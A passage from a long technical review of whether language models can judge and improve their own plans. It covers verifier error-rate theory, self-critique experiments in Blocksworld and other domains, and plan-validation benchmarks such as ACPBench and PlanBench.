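whatever the starting accuracy. With CL at 90% and CS at 10%, the limit is 50%. A model that starts at 20% improves towards it, and a model that starts at 80% gets worse. This may be one reason why self-correction often hurts on tasks that a model already does well. A perfect verifier makes CL equal to 1, and the theory then predicts that accuracy will climb to 100%. GPT-4 with a sound verifier came nowhere near that, again because some problems stayed out of reach.

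A weak judge can still help if it rarely changes right answers to wrong ones. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, answered 3,500 trivia questions, judged its answers and then reconsidered them. It recognised only half of its wrong answers, and when it changed a wrong answer, the new one was right 27% of the time. Accuracy still rose from 58.5% to 63.2%. The published rates imply that revision corrected about 5.8% of all answers and spoiled about 1.1%. A mistaken revision does less harm in trivia than in planning, because a trivia answer doesn't depend on earlier ones.

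### Checking every step

Many reasoning models check their work before they have a complete answer. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) analyses this kind of checking with an idealised problem that takes n steps. The model proposes each step correctly with probability μ. A verifier accepts or rejects the step, and the model tries again after every rejection. The verifier rejects correct steps at rate e₋ and accepts incorrect ones at rate e₊.

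Without checking, the chance of a right answer is μⁿ. With checking and unlimited retries, it is

( μ(1 − e₋) / (μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊) )ⁿ

The expression in the brackets is the earlier formula for accepted plans, with μ in place of p, 1 − e₋ in place of t, and e₊ in place of f. Yu and colleagues prove that checking helps if and only if e₋ + e₊ is below 1, or equivalently t exceeds f, so a judge only has to do better than random guessing.

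A modest gain in accuracy on each step compounds over many steps. With μ = 0.8, e₋ = 0.3 and e₊ = 0.2, checking raises the accuracy of a single step from 80% to 93%, and the chance of a right answer after ten steps from 11% to 50%.

False rejections also slow the process. The expected number of attempts is n / (μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊), or about 17 for the ten steps in the example. If e₋ rises to 0.7, the expected number is about 36. Yu and colleagues conclude that when computing time is limited, false rejections are worse than false acceptances. This holds for their setting, in which the score is the share of right answers. For someone about to carry out a plan, an invalid plan that the judge has approved may be much worse than no plan.

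The proof assumes that the tenth attempt at a step is as good as the first. Yu and colleagues relax this assumption in an appendix, where a rejection can be a sign that the model is struggling. If the chance of proposing and accepting a correct step can fall to k times its previous value with each new attempt, checking is sure to help when e₋ is below k(1 − μ)(1 − e₊). In the ten-step example with k = 0.5, this lowers the limit on e₋ from 0.8 to 0.08. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a judge that doesn't meet it may still be useful. The limit also falls as μ approaches 1, so a good planner needs a more careful judge. Such a planner makes fewer mistakes for the judge to catch and proposes more correct steps that the judge could wrongly reject.

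Their experiments trained very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to multiply whole numbers and solve Sudoku puzzles. The models had 1, 4 or 16 million parameters and used no ordinary language. A program labelled sample steps as right or wrong, and the models learned to predict those labels. On multiplications with six to eight digits, where each model gave one verdict per step, the results were:

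| Model size | Correct steps rejected | Incorrect steps accepted | Accuracy without checking | Accuracy with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 37.6% | 3.8% | 52.7% | 44.6% |
| 4 million | 23.6% | 2.4% | 56.9% | 62.2% |
| 16 million | 13.9% | 1.4% | 65.2% | 76.7% |

The smallest model easily meets the condition in the theorem, since its two error rates add up to 41%, but checking lowered its score by eight points. The experiment differed from the theory in at least two ways that could explain this. Each model had a limited number of checked steps, after which it continued without checking. In multiplication, the first attempt at a step also used the model's most likely output, while later attempts were more random, so a wrongly rejected step tended to be replaced by a worse one. The table doesn't isolate the effect of false rejections, because the larger models were better at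 both multiplication and judging.

### How reinforcement learning changed the judge

Yu and colleagues then trained the models further with reinforcement learning, rewarding them only for a correct final answer. Developers train many large reasoning models in a similar way. After this training, the 4-million-parameter model got 77.0% of the same multiplications right when it checked its work, up from 62.2%.

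After this training, the model rejected fewer correct steps but accepted many more incorrect ones. The false rejection rate fell from 23.6% to 1.8%, while the false acceptance rate rose from 2.4% to 55.5%. An acceptance had multiplied the odds that a step was correct by about 32 before the training, but multiplied them by less than 2 afterwards. The higher score came mostly from better first attempts. Accuracy without checking rose from 56.9% to 73.6%, while the benefit of checking shrank from 5.3 percentage points to 3.4.

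The pattern was common across the models and tasks. False rejections fell by more than five points in 25 cases, and false acceptances rose in 20 of those. Yu and colleagues suggest that leniency is easy to learn because it requires changing only a few parameters, and that it helps because false rejections use up a limited number of steps. In a separate test, they made checking optional and held the error rates at set values. By the end of training, the model checked 59.8% of its steps when the false rejection rate was 10%, and none when it was 40%.

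So a model can learn to reason better while its verdicts become less informative, and a higher score on problems is not evidence of better judgement. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether this also happens in large language models. The result also depends on what the training rewards. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), small language models trained on verification itself became much more accurate at judging their own solutions and another model's.

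### How accurate must a judge be?

The best-known threshold comes from *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024), which studied models that are now several generations old. The study had CodeLlama-13B write database queries and short programs for school maths problems, and compared three ways of using a judge. Re-ranking takes several complete answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Iterative correction revises the best answer for up to ten rounds. Tree search builds answers piece by piece and extends the most promising partial ones.

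The researchers controlled the judge's accuracy by taking scores based on the true answer and inverting a chosen fraction of them at random. On database queries, the judge had to be about 80% accurate before any of the three methods (re-ranking, tree search and iterative correction) beat taking the model's most likely answer. Tree search needed a judge about 90% accurate to overtake re-ranking. Iterative correction was usually no better than re-ranking until the judge was perfect.

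The 80% figure doesn't necessarily contradict the theory that anything better than guessing helps. Under that theory, accepted proposals should be better than an average proposal, but the experiment compared them with the model's most likely answer, which is probably better than the random samples the judge had to choose from.

The real judges available at the time were mostly not accurate enough. When GPT-4 Turbo was given one right and one wrong database query, it scored the right one higher about 76% of the time. On maths, the figure was 93.8%. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower than the other methods.

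The loop formula implies that the accuracy a judge needs depends on how often the planner proposes valid plans, so the 90% figure shouldn't be treated as a fixed requirement for formal planning. Suppose that a judge is equally accurate on valid and invalid plans, and that 95% of the plans it accepts must be valid. It must then be right 96.6% of the time if 40% of proposals are valid, and 99.7% of the time if only 5% are. The risk of error is greater on problems the planner can't solve, because every round gives the judge another chance to accept an invalid plan. Even with a false positive rate of 1%, it will accept one within 15 rounds on 14% of such problems.

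A model that judges most of its answers correctly can also make its results worse, by flagging right answers as wrong and then spoiling them. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that most of the models it tested were 60% to 80% accurate at judging their own answers, yet over repeated rounds they broke more right answers than they fixed wrong ones. In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, 80 are right, and the model is 70% accurate at judging both right and wrong answers. It therefore flags 24 right answers and 14 wrong ones. If revision breaks half of the flagged right answers and fixes 30% of the flagged wrong ones, the model loses 12 right answers and gains about four. In the study, a safeguard based on the model's confidence prevented many of these losses and made the net effect positive in nearly every round.

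The search method also affects the threshold. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) used a small model as the judge, trained to estimate whether a partial answer would lead to a correct one. On school maths, the accuracy of a standard tree search fell from 56.7% to 53.6% when it had more computing time. With the same judge and a different rule for choosing which branches to explore, accuracy rose to 58.4%. The standard rule had concentrated on a few branches and neglected others that might have been better. On the Game of 24, both kinds of tree search scored above 80% with the extra computing time, compared with 54.1% for re-ranking with the same judge. These are averages over many settings of a single 7-billion-parameter model, but they show that a disappointing search result doesn't by itself prove that the judge is inaccurate.

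## Under what conditions does self-critique improve plans?

The GPT-4 studies left open whether a language model would judge plans better if told exactly how to check them. Valmeekam and colleagues suggested trying chain-of-thought prompts next, which ask a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The most detailed attempt came two years later from Google DeepMind. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro raised its Blocksworld score from 49.8% to 89.3% by criticising its own plans. They used model versions from October 2024, so these results are at least two model generations out of date.

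### A loop with a stricter check

The loop itself is much like the earlier ones:

1. The model receives the domain file, usually 16 solved problems, and a new problem, and writes a plan.
2. In a separate prompt, the same model receives the domain file, the problem and the plan, and checks the plan.
3. If it concludes that the plan is correct, the loop stops and returns that plan.
4. Otherwise, the program adds the plan and the critique to the planning prompt, asks the model to explain and fix the error, and goes back to step 1.

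After ten revisions the loop returns whatever plan it has.

Step 2 is the main novelty. For every action, the model must copy the preconditions from the domain file, decide whether each one holds, and write out the resulting state. The prompt forbids skipping steps, and the model must finish with "the plan is correct", "the plan is wrong" or "goal not reached". VAL runs essentially the same procedure, but here the model carries it out in text and can make a mistake at any line. In some runs, the prompt also contained eight worked examples of such checks. In others, the model checked each plan five times and the majority verdict decided the result, with ties counting as rejections.

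One of the published examples starts with a tower of four blocks (5 on 2 on 1 on 4) and a loose block 3. The goal is to have 2 on 5, 3 on 2 and 1 on 4. Gemini's first plan dismantles the top of the tower, puts 3 on 2 and 5 on 3, and then tries to pick up 2 from underneath them. The check stops there because 2 isn't clear. The second plan tries to pull out 3 first, but 5 is on top of it, which the check also catches. The third plan reaches the goal in six actions but then tries to pick up 1 from the table. That fails because 1 never left 4. The fourth plan lifts 1 off 4 and puts it back, which is unnecessary but legal, and Gemini accepts it.

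All four verdicts are right, but one of the written states lists block 3 as both clear and not clear. The appendix also reprints the faulty first plan just above the final check, while the check goes through the fourth plan. The Mystery Blocksworld example has a similar mismatch. These mismatches are probably editing errors. If they aren't, the model was checking plans other than the ones it had received.

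### How large were the gains?

The table shows the percentage of problems that Gemini 1.5 Pro solved, with 95% confidence intervals. In the "VAL" column, the feedback came from the validator instead of the model. The last column is the gain from self-critique divided by the gain from VAL. In Logistics, trucks and planes deliver packages between cities, and in Mini-Grid, a robot finds its way through rooms with keys.

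| Problems | First attempt | Self-critique | VAL | Share of VAL's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8 ± 4.0 | 85.5 ± 2.8 | 91.5 ± 2.3 | 86% |
| Same, five votes | 49.8 ± 4.0 | 89.3 ± 2.5 | 91.5 ± 2.3 | 95% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2 ± 3.1 | 79.5 ± 2.5 | 92.7 ± 1.6 | 63% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3 ± 3.3 | 35.2 ± 3.8 | 37.3 ± 3.9 | 86% |
| Same, five votes | 22.3 ± 3.3 | 37.8 ± 3.9 | 37.3 ± 3.9 | all |
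| Logistics | 60.7 ± 3.9 | 93.2 ± 1.8 | 95.0 ± 1.7 | 95% |
| Logistics, hard | 18.9 ± 2.4 | 32.8 ± 2.9 | 38.8 ± 3.9 | 70% |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7 ± 3.9 | 75.2 ± 3.5 | 79.8 ± 3.2 | 79% |
| Mini-Grid, hard | 39.7 ± 4.0 | 43.5 ± 4.0 | 52.3 ± 4.0 | 30% |

Each figure is based on hundreds of problems, so chance can't explain these gains, except on the hard version of Mini-Grid, where the intervals overlap. By the same measure, GPT-4's self-critique in ordinary Blocksworld produced about a third of the gain that VAL did (15 points versus 47).

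Self-critique achieved a smaller share of VAL's gain on the harder version of each task, probably because harder problems need longer plans, which give the model more chances to get the state wrong. Mini-Grid's long problem descriptions were a further disadvantage, because they made some loops reach the prompt length limit and stop early.

On Mystery Blocksworld, self-critique with five votes solved as many problems as VAL did, but both left more than 60% unsolved. Equal scores don't make them equally reliable, because the user knows which problems VAL left unsolved, while a model critiquing itself may approve some of its failed plans.

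Other models also improved, but by different amounts. With the same 16 solved problems and no worked checks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 68.0% to 89.5% on the smaller Blocksworld problems, and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, improved modestly on Logistics and not at all on Blocksworld. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that larger and more capable models are better at improving their own plans. These results fit that explanation, though four models are not many to generalise from.

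They also tested nine domains from the AutoPlanBench collection, with 21 problems in each and only one solved example in the planning prompt. Some scores rose sharply, from 4.7% to 91.4% on Satellite and from 3.8% to 100% on Movie. Movie can't be a hard domain, because an earlier study had already reached 100% on it with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt. A jump from almost no problems solved to all of them probably means that one round of checking corrected a simple error. A better first prompt might have achieved the same, which was Huang and colleagues' complaint about some of the self-correction results of 2023.

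### Which instructions did the work?

Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of the critique prompt to see which ones mattered, rerunning the loop on 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks. First attempts scored between 55% and 57% in every run.

| Critique prompt | Solved after the loop (%) | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt with eight worked checks, five votes | 84.6 ± 2.2 | 14.0 |
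| Same, two votes | 84.5 ± 2.2 | 12.2 |
| Same, one vote | 79.7 ± 2.5 | 6.3 |
| No worked checks | 79.5 ± 2.5 | 6.1 |
| Also no domain file | 74.4 ± 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Also no instruction to look up preconditions and write states | 64.0 ± 3.1 | 4.1 |
| Also no instruction to verify each action | 57.5 ± 3.1 | 3.4 |

The last prompt told the model only to "verify the plan as chain-of-thought". The first attempts in that run scored 56.1%, so the loop produced no measurable improvement. Spelling out the procedure, rather than making a general request to reason, added more than 20 points.

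However, the removals are cumulative. The prompt that scored 57.5% lacked the domain file as well as the checking instructions, so the missing step-by-step check can't explain the whole fall. The largest single drop, about ten points, came from removing the instruction to look up preconditions and write out states. Removing the domain file lowered the score by only five points, presumably because Gemini's training data already covered the rules of Blocksworld. It would surely reduce the score more in a domain that the training data didn't cover.

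Two votes helped as much as five. With two votes, a single rejection makes a tie, so a plan passes only if both checks accept it. This suggests that voting helps mainly by stopping false acceptances. Bohnet and colleagues report that these false positives are by far the most common error in their loop and that false negatives are very rare.

The number of calls gives a rough estimate of the false positive rate, the share of invalid plans that the model accepted. Without worked checks, the model made about 6,100 calls, half to write plans and half to judge them, so it judged about 3,050 plans. If it almost never rejected a valid plan, about 795 of these were valid and 2,255 were invalid. The loop ended with 205 invalid plans, so the model accepted at most 205 of the 2,255, or 9%. The same calculation gives about 38% for the weakest prompt. GPT-4's rate in its own Blocksworld loop was probably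 between 13% and 22%.

Even if a model wrongly approves only 9% of invalid plans, it has about a 65% chance of approving one over 11 rounds on a problem it can't solve. This is how one final plan in five can still be invalid.

### Why did GPT-4 do so much worse?

The two groups used the same kind of loop on the same kind of problem, but almost everything else differed:

| | GPT-4 studies | Bohnet and colleagues |
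|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 (2023) | Gemini 1.5 Pro and others (October 2024) |
| Language of the problems | English | PDDL |
| Solved problems in the planning prompt | 1 | 16 in most tests |
| Worked checks in the critique prompt | none | none or 8 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | little or none; free-form in a later test | preconditions and state for every action |
| Votes per verdict | 1 | 1, 2 or 5 |
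| Problems per Blocksworld score | 100 | 600 or 1,000 |

GPT-4 improved in ordinary Blocksworld too, so the results conflict less than the abstracts suggest. They still differ on how large the gain can be and on Mystery Blocksworld, where Gemini improved but GPT-4 didn't.

Bohnet and colleagues ran a useful test of the differences by giving Gemini 1.5 Pro a single solved problem and the critique prompts that Stechly and colleagues had written for GPT-4. They tried English and PDDL, with and without reasoning before the verdict:

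| Language | Critique prompt | First attempt | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Verdict in a fixed format | 18.5 ± 3.1 | 19.2 ± 3.1 |
| English | Reasoning, then verdict | 20.3 ± 3.2 | 29.7 ± 3.7 |
| PDDL | Verdict in a fixed format | 40.3 ± 3.9 | 47.3 ± 4.0 |
| PDDL | Reasoning, then verdict | 39.2 ± 4.0 | 65.0 ± 3.8 |

Switching from English to PDDL doubled the score on the first attempt. Having the model reason before giving its verdict raised the gain from self-critique from about 1 point to 9 in English, and from 7 to 26 in PDDL. Together, these changes explain much of the gap between the studies. Each also increased the benefit of the other, perhaps because PDDL lists the preconditions in a form that is easy to copy and compare.

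A better model is not enough to explain the difference in results. When problems were written in English, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved only half as many as GPT-4 on the first attempt, and it gained less from self-critique. Reasoning before the verdict is not enough either, since it made almost no difference to GPT-4's results in the Blocksworld loop. However, GPT-4's prompt asked for "intermediate reasoning steps" without telling it to write out the state after each action. No one seems to have tested the 2023 version of GPT-4 with PDDL and the stricter check, so we don't know how much of the difference is due to the model. GPT-4o, which did get PDDL, the stricter check and 16 examples, gained 21 points, not much more than GPT-4's 15.

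Gemini gained the remaining 20 points, from 65.0% to 85.5%, from the extra solved problems, which raised its first-attempt score by about ten points, and from the stricter prompt with its worked checks. Voting added four more points, and about five on the larger problems.

The stricter check may also improve the critiques themselves. Stechly and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the first action that failed and its unmet preconditions. GPT-4 rejected 70 prepared Blocksworld plans that contained an impossible action, but gave the right reason for only 8. It also rejected 25 such plans of its own, and gave the right reason for none. If a model goes through the plan in order and stops at the first false precondition, a correct rejection should usually come with the correct reason. Bohnet and colleagues didn't score the critiques separately, so this is a guess based on how the check works and a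 few printed examples.

### Does it really work without an external verifier?

The claim is that the model improves its plans without outside feedback. This is true while the loop runs, since VAL grades only the final plan. But the researchers also used VAL to prepare the best-scoring version. They wrote one worked check by hand, had the model produce more on training problems, and kept those whose verdicts matched VAL's.

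Including worked checks in the critique prompt made little difference. The version without them, which used no validator in its critique prompt, scored 79.5%, compared with 79.7% for the version with them. The Logistics and Mini-Grid results, and those for GPT-4o and Claude, also come from prompts without worked checks.

The dependence on a correct domain file is a bigger limitation. Bohnet and colleagues argue that it is unrealistic to assume a perfect checker for most planning tasks of interest, such as holiday trips and meeting schedules, but their experiments give the model a complete and correct PDDL description. Anyone who has that can run VAL, which is faster, cheaper and more accurate, or a formal planner, which would probably solve these small problems outright. Bohnet and colleagues also argue that planning suits self-critique better than general reasoning does, because its rules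 are explicit and a checker can follow them. That seems right, but people need self-critique least when the rules are explicit, because they can use these other tools. The English version is the closest thing to a test without formal rules, and the best score on it was 29.7%.

### Is it the critique or just the extra attempts?

The study has no control for repeated attempts. It compares a single attempt with a loop of up to 11 attempts. In the loop, the model made about six calls per problem, or 14 with five votes, and checking produces far more text than planning does. A fair test would use the same amount of compute on fresh attempts and have the model judge each one with the strict prompt, but never show it the critiques.

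As with GPT-4's Blocksworld loop, extra attempts alone can't explain the gain. But without a control in which the model simply starts again each time it rejects a plan, we can't tell whether the written criticism helped with the next plan. Either is possible, since GPT-4 benefited from VAL's error messages in Blocksworld but not in the other tasks. The control would also need some randomness, because most of these runs used a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer to the same prompt every time.

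Outside planning, self-critique can do worse than simply sampling more answers when both use the same amount of compute. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested seven prompting methods on school and competition maths, using small open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. It compared each method with a majority vote over as many fresh answers as the model could generate with the same number of tokens. None of the methods reliably beat the vote. Methods in which a model inspected its own work scored below the vote in all 18 comparisons, and at 7 billion parameters, rewriting was still 3.6 to 10.1 points worse. The smallest model never retried, because it judged all its answers correct.

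These results don't transfer directly to planning. Correct attempts at a maths problem tend to agree because there is one right answer, so a majority vote can find it, whereas a planning problem usually has many valid plans and correct attempts may all differ. That may be why choosing the most common plan barely helped GPT-4 in Blocksworld. Planning therefore needs some way to check the plans, which makes a judge of moderate quality more useful there than in maths. Still, Mirzaei's study shows how much of an apparent gain can disappear once the simpler method gets the same budget.

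### Replications and later results

No independent group appears to have repeated the DeepMind experiment, and the researchers behind the GPT-4 studies don't seem to have replied to it. Papers from 2026 mostly repeat the older conclusion. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026), a study of how to divide computing time between revising an answer and starting over, notes that self-correction without outside feedback often fails to improve planning. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026), which trains models to repair workflows, credits the gains to sound external verifiers. Both base these statements on research from 2023 and 2024, so neither adds new evidence against the DeepMind result.

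*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), however, found that neither a critic nor a memory of past reflections improved on ReAct, a standard method in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. It gave agents tasks in ordinary language and checked every action against a PDDL model that the agents couldn't see. Most failed episodes ended because an agent tried an action whose preconditions weren't met, which is the kind of error a strict check should catch.

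The two results are compatible because Gemini's critic had the preconditions in PDDL, while the agents had only a description in words. In the DeepMind tests, self-critique was also much weaker in English than in PDDL. Asking for reasoning or a plan first raised success by up to 20 points for three of the four models, but no prompting strategy helped Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

Many system builders have avoided the question by having something other than the language model judge plans. *SAGE* (2026) checks a robot's planned actions with hand-written rules, specifically to avoid a model's bias towards its own work. *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning* (2026) translates a symbolic verifier's error reports into instructions that the model can follow. In *Self-CriTeach*, a model writes planning domains that supply training examples and rewards, so despite its name, the paper does not test self-critique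 during planning.

Google has added a critic to its coding agent, Jules. The critic is a second agent that reviews and refines any plan that goes ahead without human approval. *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (Google, 2026) reports that this reduced task failure rates by 9.5%. If that is a relative reduction, a failure rate of 20% would fall to about 18%. The announcement doesn't describe the tasks or the comparison, and coding plans have no equivalent of VAL to show how many of the critic's objections were right.

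## How accurately do recent reasoning models judge formal plans?

A model's score in a self-critique loop depends on how well it writes and revises plans as well as how well it judges them. Tests in which the model only judges a finished plan measure judgement alone. Scores on these tests have risen substantially since the GPT-4 studies, but most of the evidence comes from short plans in well-known domains.

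### ACPBench and the models of 2024

Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025) built *ACPBench* to test seven skills that planning requires, such as recognising which actions are possible and predicting their effects. They generated the questions from PDDL problems in 13 domains and used hand-written templates to put them into English. The test set has ten questions per domain for each skill, in both a yes/no and a multiple-choice format.

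In the validation task, the model reads a starting situation, a goal and a list of actions. The multiple-choice version offers four descriptions of the list:

- It contains a malformed action, such as driving a truck into an aeroplane.
- Its actions are well formed, but one of them can't be carried out.
- Every action works, but the goal isn't reached.
- It is a plan.

The yes/no version asks about one property at a time. These are the scores on validation when the prompt included two worked examples, in percent:

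| Model | Yes/no | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 61.5 | 53.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.2 | 62.9 |
| o1-mini | 81.5 | 56.2 |
| o1-preview | 90.0 | 63.1 |

OpenAI's o1 models were early reasoning models, which generate a long chain of thought before they answer. Validation was o1-preview's weakest task in the multiple-choice format and one of the hardest for the other models. The paper's introduction gives GPT-4o's validation score as 52.5%, but the results tables list that figure under another task, which asks whether an action can ever become possible. A score of exactly 52.5% is also impossible with 130 questions.

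Kokel and colleagues conclude that o1's gains over ordinary language models came on multiple-choice questions, not yes/no ones. This table shows the opposite for validation, where o1-preview beat Llama by 13 points on yes/no questions but barely beat it on multiple choice. Without the worked examples, however, o1-preview's multiple-choice score rose to 70.8% and Llama's fell to 50.0%, so the comparison depends heavily on the prompt.

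Neither format directly measures whether a model can tell if a plan works. Three of the four multiple-choice options describe faults, so a model can recognize that a plan fails and still lose the point by choosing the wrong fault. The wording may also have lowered scores, because the benchmark calls a list with an impossible action "valid" but "not applicable". The yes/no score can be too high, because some questions ask only about malformed actions, which a model can spot without tracking the state. o1-preview's accuracy at judging whether plans work was therefore probably between its two scores.

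Kokel and colleagues also trained a small model, Granite 8B, on questions from eight of the domains. Its yes/no validation score rose from 45% to 100% in those domains and from 46% to 80% in the five domains it hadn't seen. A small model can evidently learn to check plans, though some of what this one learned didn't carry over to new domains.

### Finding the first impossible action

Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025) removed the answer choices in *ACPBench Hard*, a harder version of the benchmark. For its validation task, they took a valid plan, replaced one action at random with an impossible one, and asked which action was the first to fail. o1-mini answered 78% of these questions correctly, while the larger o1-preview scored no more than 66%.

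This tests a model's ability to critique plans more than its ability to judge whether they are valid, because the model has to locate the fault. Every plan in the test is broken, and the model can tell this from the question, so a model that would reject half of all good plans can still score 100%. The scores therefore give neither a false positive rate nor a false negative rate.

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven open-weight models the same 130 questions. The models came from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families and had up to 27 billion parameters. The study compared answering directly, thinking first, and working inside a coding agent that could keep notes in files. When thinking, the Qwen3.5 models could write up to 32,768 tokens (fragments of words) and the Gemma models up to 16,384. Each model answered each question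 once. One appendix says the models ran at their developers' recommended settings, but another gives a temperature of zero, which would allow almost no randomness in the answers.

In further experiments, they tried other methods on two of the models. One gave the model notes on its earlier failures, much as in *Reflexion*. Another had the model write a Python program that encoded the problem and worked out the answer. The validation scores, in percent, were:

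| Method | Qwen3.5 27B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking, then answering | 93.1 | 93.1 |
| Same, with notes on earlier failures | 96.2 | 94.6 |
| Writing a program | 55.4 | 28.5 |

By reasoning alone, both models found the first impossible action in 121 of 130 plans (93%), 15 percentage points above o1-mini. The researchers could run them on a single machine with four graphics cards. Adding the notes raised accuracy by at most three points, which could be chance.

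Writing a program lowered accuracy because the models had trouble describing the problem in code, even though a program can follow a plan without losing track of the state. Across the benchmark's eight tasks, Qwen's program worked out the possible states correctly on only 325 of 1,040 questions, and its final answer was right on all 325. Gemma used up its token budget on about half of its attempts to write a program, and on 35% of questions it never produced one that ran.

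Many models scored lower. The average for validation was 45.5% in this open format and 71% in the yes/no format, though these averages include models with fewer than a billion parameters. Huang and colleagues didn't test the leading proprietary models of the time, such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, because of cost and because they wanted the results to be reproducible.

### GPT-5's verdicts on PlanBench

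*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest accuracy. The study used the verification problems in PlanBench, a public collection of planning tasks for language models, and simplified them so that the only possible answers were valid and invalid. GPT-4o and GPT-5 each judged the plans in two ways, with GPT-5's reasoning effort set to "low".

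In the direct method, the model read the English description and gave a verdict. In the formal method, it translated the description into the input language of NuSMV, a model checker. A model checker is a program that explores the states a system can reach and tests whether a given property holds. The model saw one example of such a translation, which works as follows:

1. Every fact becomes a variable that is true or false.
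2. The starting situation sets the initial values.
3. Every action becomes a rule that changes some variables if its preconditions hold.
4. A counter steps through the plan's actions in order.
5. The goal becomes a formula in temporal logic, which states that the goal will eventually be true.

NuSMV then accepted or rejected the plan. If it couldn't read the translation, the researchers counted the result as unknown and left that plan out of the accuracy figures.

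| Model and method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 80.4% | 97.0% | 68.0% | 0 |
| GPT-4o, formal | 52.1% | 59.2% | 45.5% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5, direct | 99.6% | 99.65% | 99.65% | 0 |
| GPT-5, formal | 95.9% | 99.4% | 93.3% | 6.9% |

Precision is the share of accepted plans that are valid, and recall is the share of valid plans that the judge accepts. Together with the number of plans accepted, they determine both error rates. About 58% of the plans were valid, which gives these approximate figures:

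| Model and method | Invalid plans accepted | Valid plans rejected | Correct verdicts out of all plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 2.9% | 32% | 80% |
| GPT-4o, formal | 40% | 54% | 34% |
| GPT-5, direct | 0.5% | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5, formal | 0.7% | 6.7% | 89% |

The error rates for the formal method cover only the plans that NuSMV decided. The last column counts an unknown result as a failure to give a verdict, as a user would. By that measure, GPT-5 scored about ten points lower with the model checker than without it, compared with four points lower when only decided plans are counted.

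When GPT-4o judged plans directly, the plans it accepted were almost always valid, but so were 31% of the plans it rejected. GPT-5 avoided nearly all of these false rejections and was no more likely to accept invalid plans.

Ramani and colleagues don't state how many plans they used, but GPT-5's direct scores would fit 491 plans with two mistakes, one invalid plan accepted and one valid plan rejected. With so few mistakes, the true error rates are uncertain. For example, if GPT-5 accepted one of about 208 invalid plans, its real false positive rate could still be between 2% and 3%.

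### Why was the direct verdict more accurate?

The model has to understand the facts, actions and goal whether it judges a plan directly or uses NuSMV, but for NuSMV it must also translate all of them correctly into an unusual language. When judging directly, it can ignore facts the plan doesn't involve, and a reasoning model can notice and fix a mistake as it works. NuSMV checks the description as written and doesn't correct translation mistakes.

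Translation mistakes should also cause more false rejections than false acceptances. If the translation omits that putting a block down empties the hand, the next "pick up" fails and NuSMV rejects a valid plan. A mistake almost anywhere in the translation can make a valid plan fail, but an invalid plan passes only if the mistake happens to remove the condition it violates. This fits GPT-5's results, in which 6.7% of valid plans were rejected and only 0.7% of invalid plans were accepted.

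The property that NuSMV tested also differs slightly from the definition of a valid plan. A plan that reaches the goal and then undoes it satisfies "eventually", even though its final state is wrong. A plan with an unnecessary illegal step could also pass if the counter moves past an impossible action and leaves the state unchanged, which the published description suggests but doesn't specify. GPT-5's low false positive rate suggests that such plans were rare in the data.

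Ramani and colleagues argue that their findings show the value of formal verification over a model's own judgement, which comes with no guarantees. The accuracy figures don't support this for the task they tested, and the formal method took about three times as long. Its real advantages are that a person can read, correct and reuse the translation, and that NuSMV gives the same answer every time. NuSMV also produces a counterexample when a property fails and can test other properties, such as whether a robot ever enters a forbidden room.

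But the guarantee covers only the translated plan. Some of GPT-5's translations passed the check without fully matching the intent of the original. VAL avoids this problem if a correct PDDL description already exists, because it needs no translation.

The 99.6% is also a limited measure of judgement. The original PlanBench task requires the model to say why a plan fails. This study dropped that part, so GPT-5 may have rejected some plans for the wrong reason, as GPT-4 often did in the earlier experiments. PlanBench has been public for years, so GPT-5 may also have seen its problems during training. The plans are probably short as well. Ramani and colleagues don't give their lengths, but *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports that the standard Blocksworld problems in PlanBench take 2 to 16 steps.

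### Do the scores hold for long plans?

Formal planners can produce much longer plans than that. In *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) ran the planner Fast Downward on 102 Blocksworld problems from planning competitions. With the planner's faster setting, its plans averaged 14 actions for the ten easiest problems and 484 for the hardest group it could solve in three minutes.

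Even a tiny risk of error per action adds up over hundreds of actions. Suppose a judge is right about 99.6% of ten-action plans and the risk is the same for every action. It would then be right about 96% of 100-action plans and 82% of 484-action plans. These figures are hypothetical and could be too high, because the model may track the state less accurately as the text grows. The ability to write plans falls much faster, with o1-preview solving 97.8% of the standard Blocksworld problems but only 23.6% of problems that needed 20 to 40 steps.

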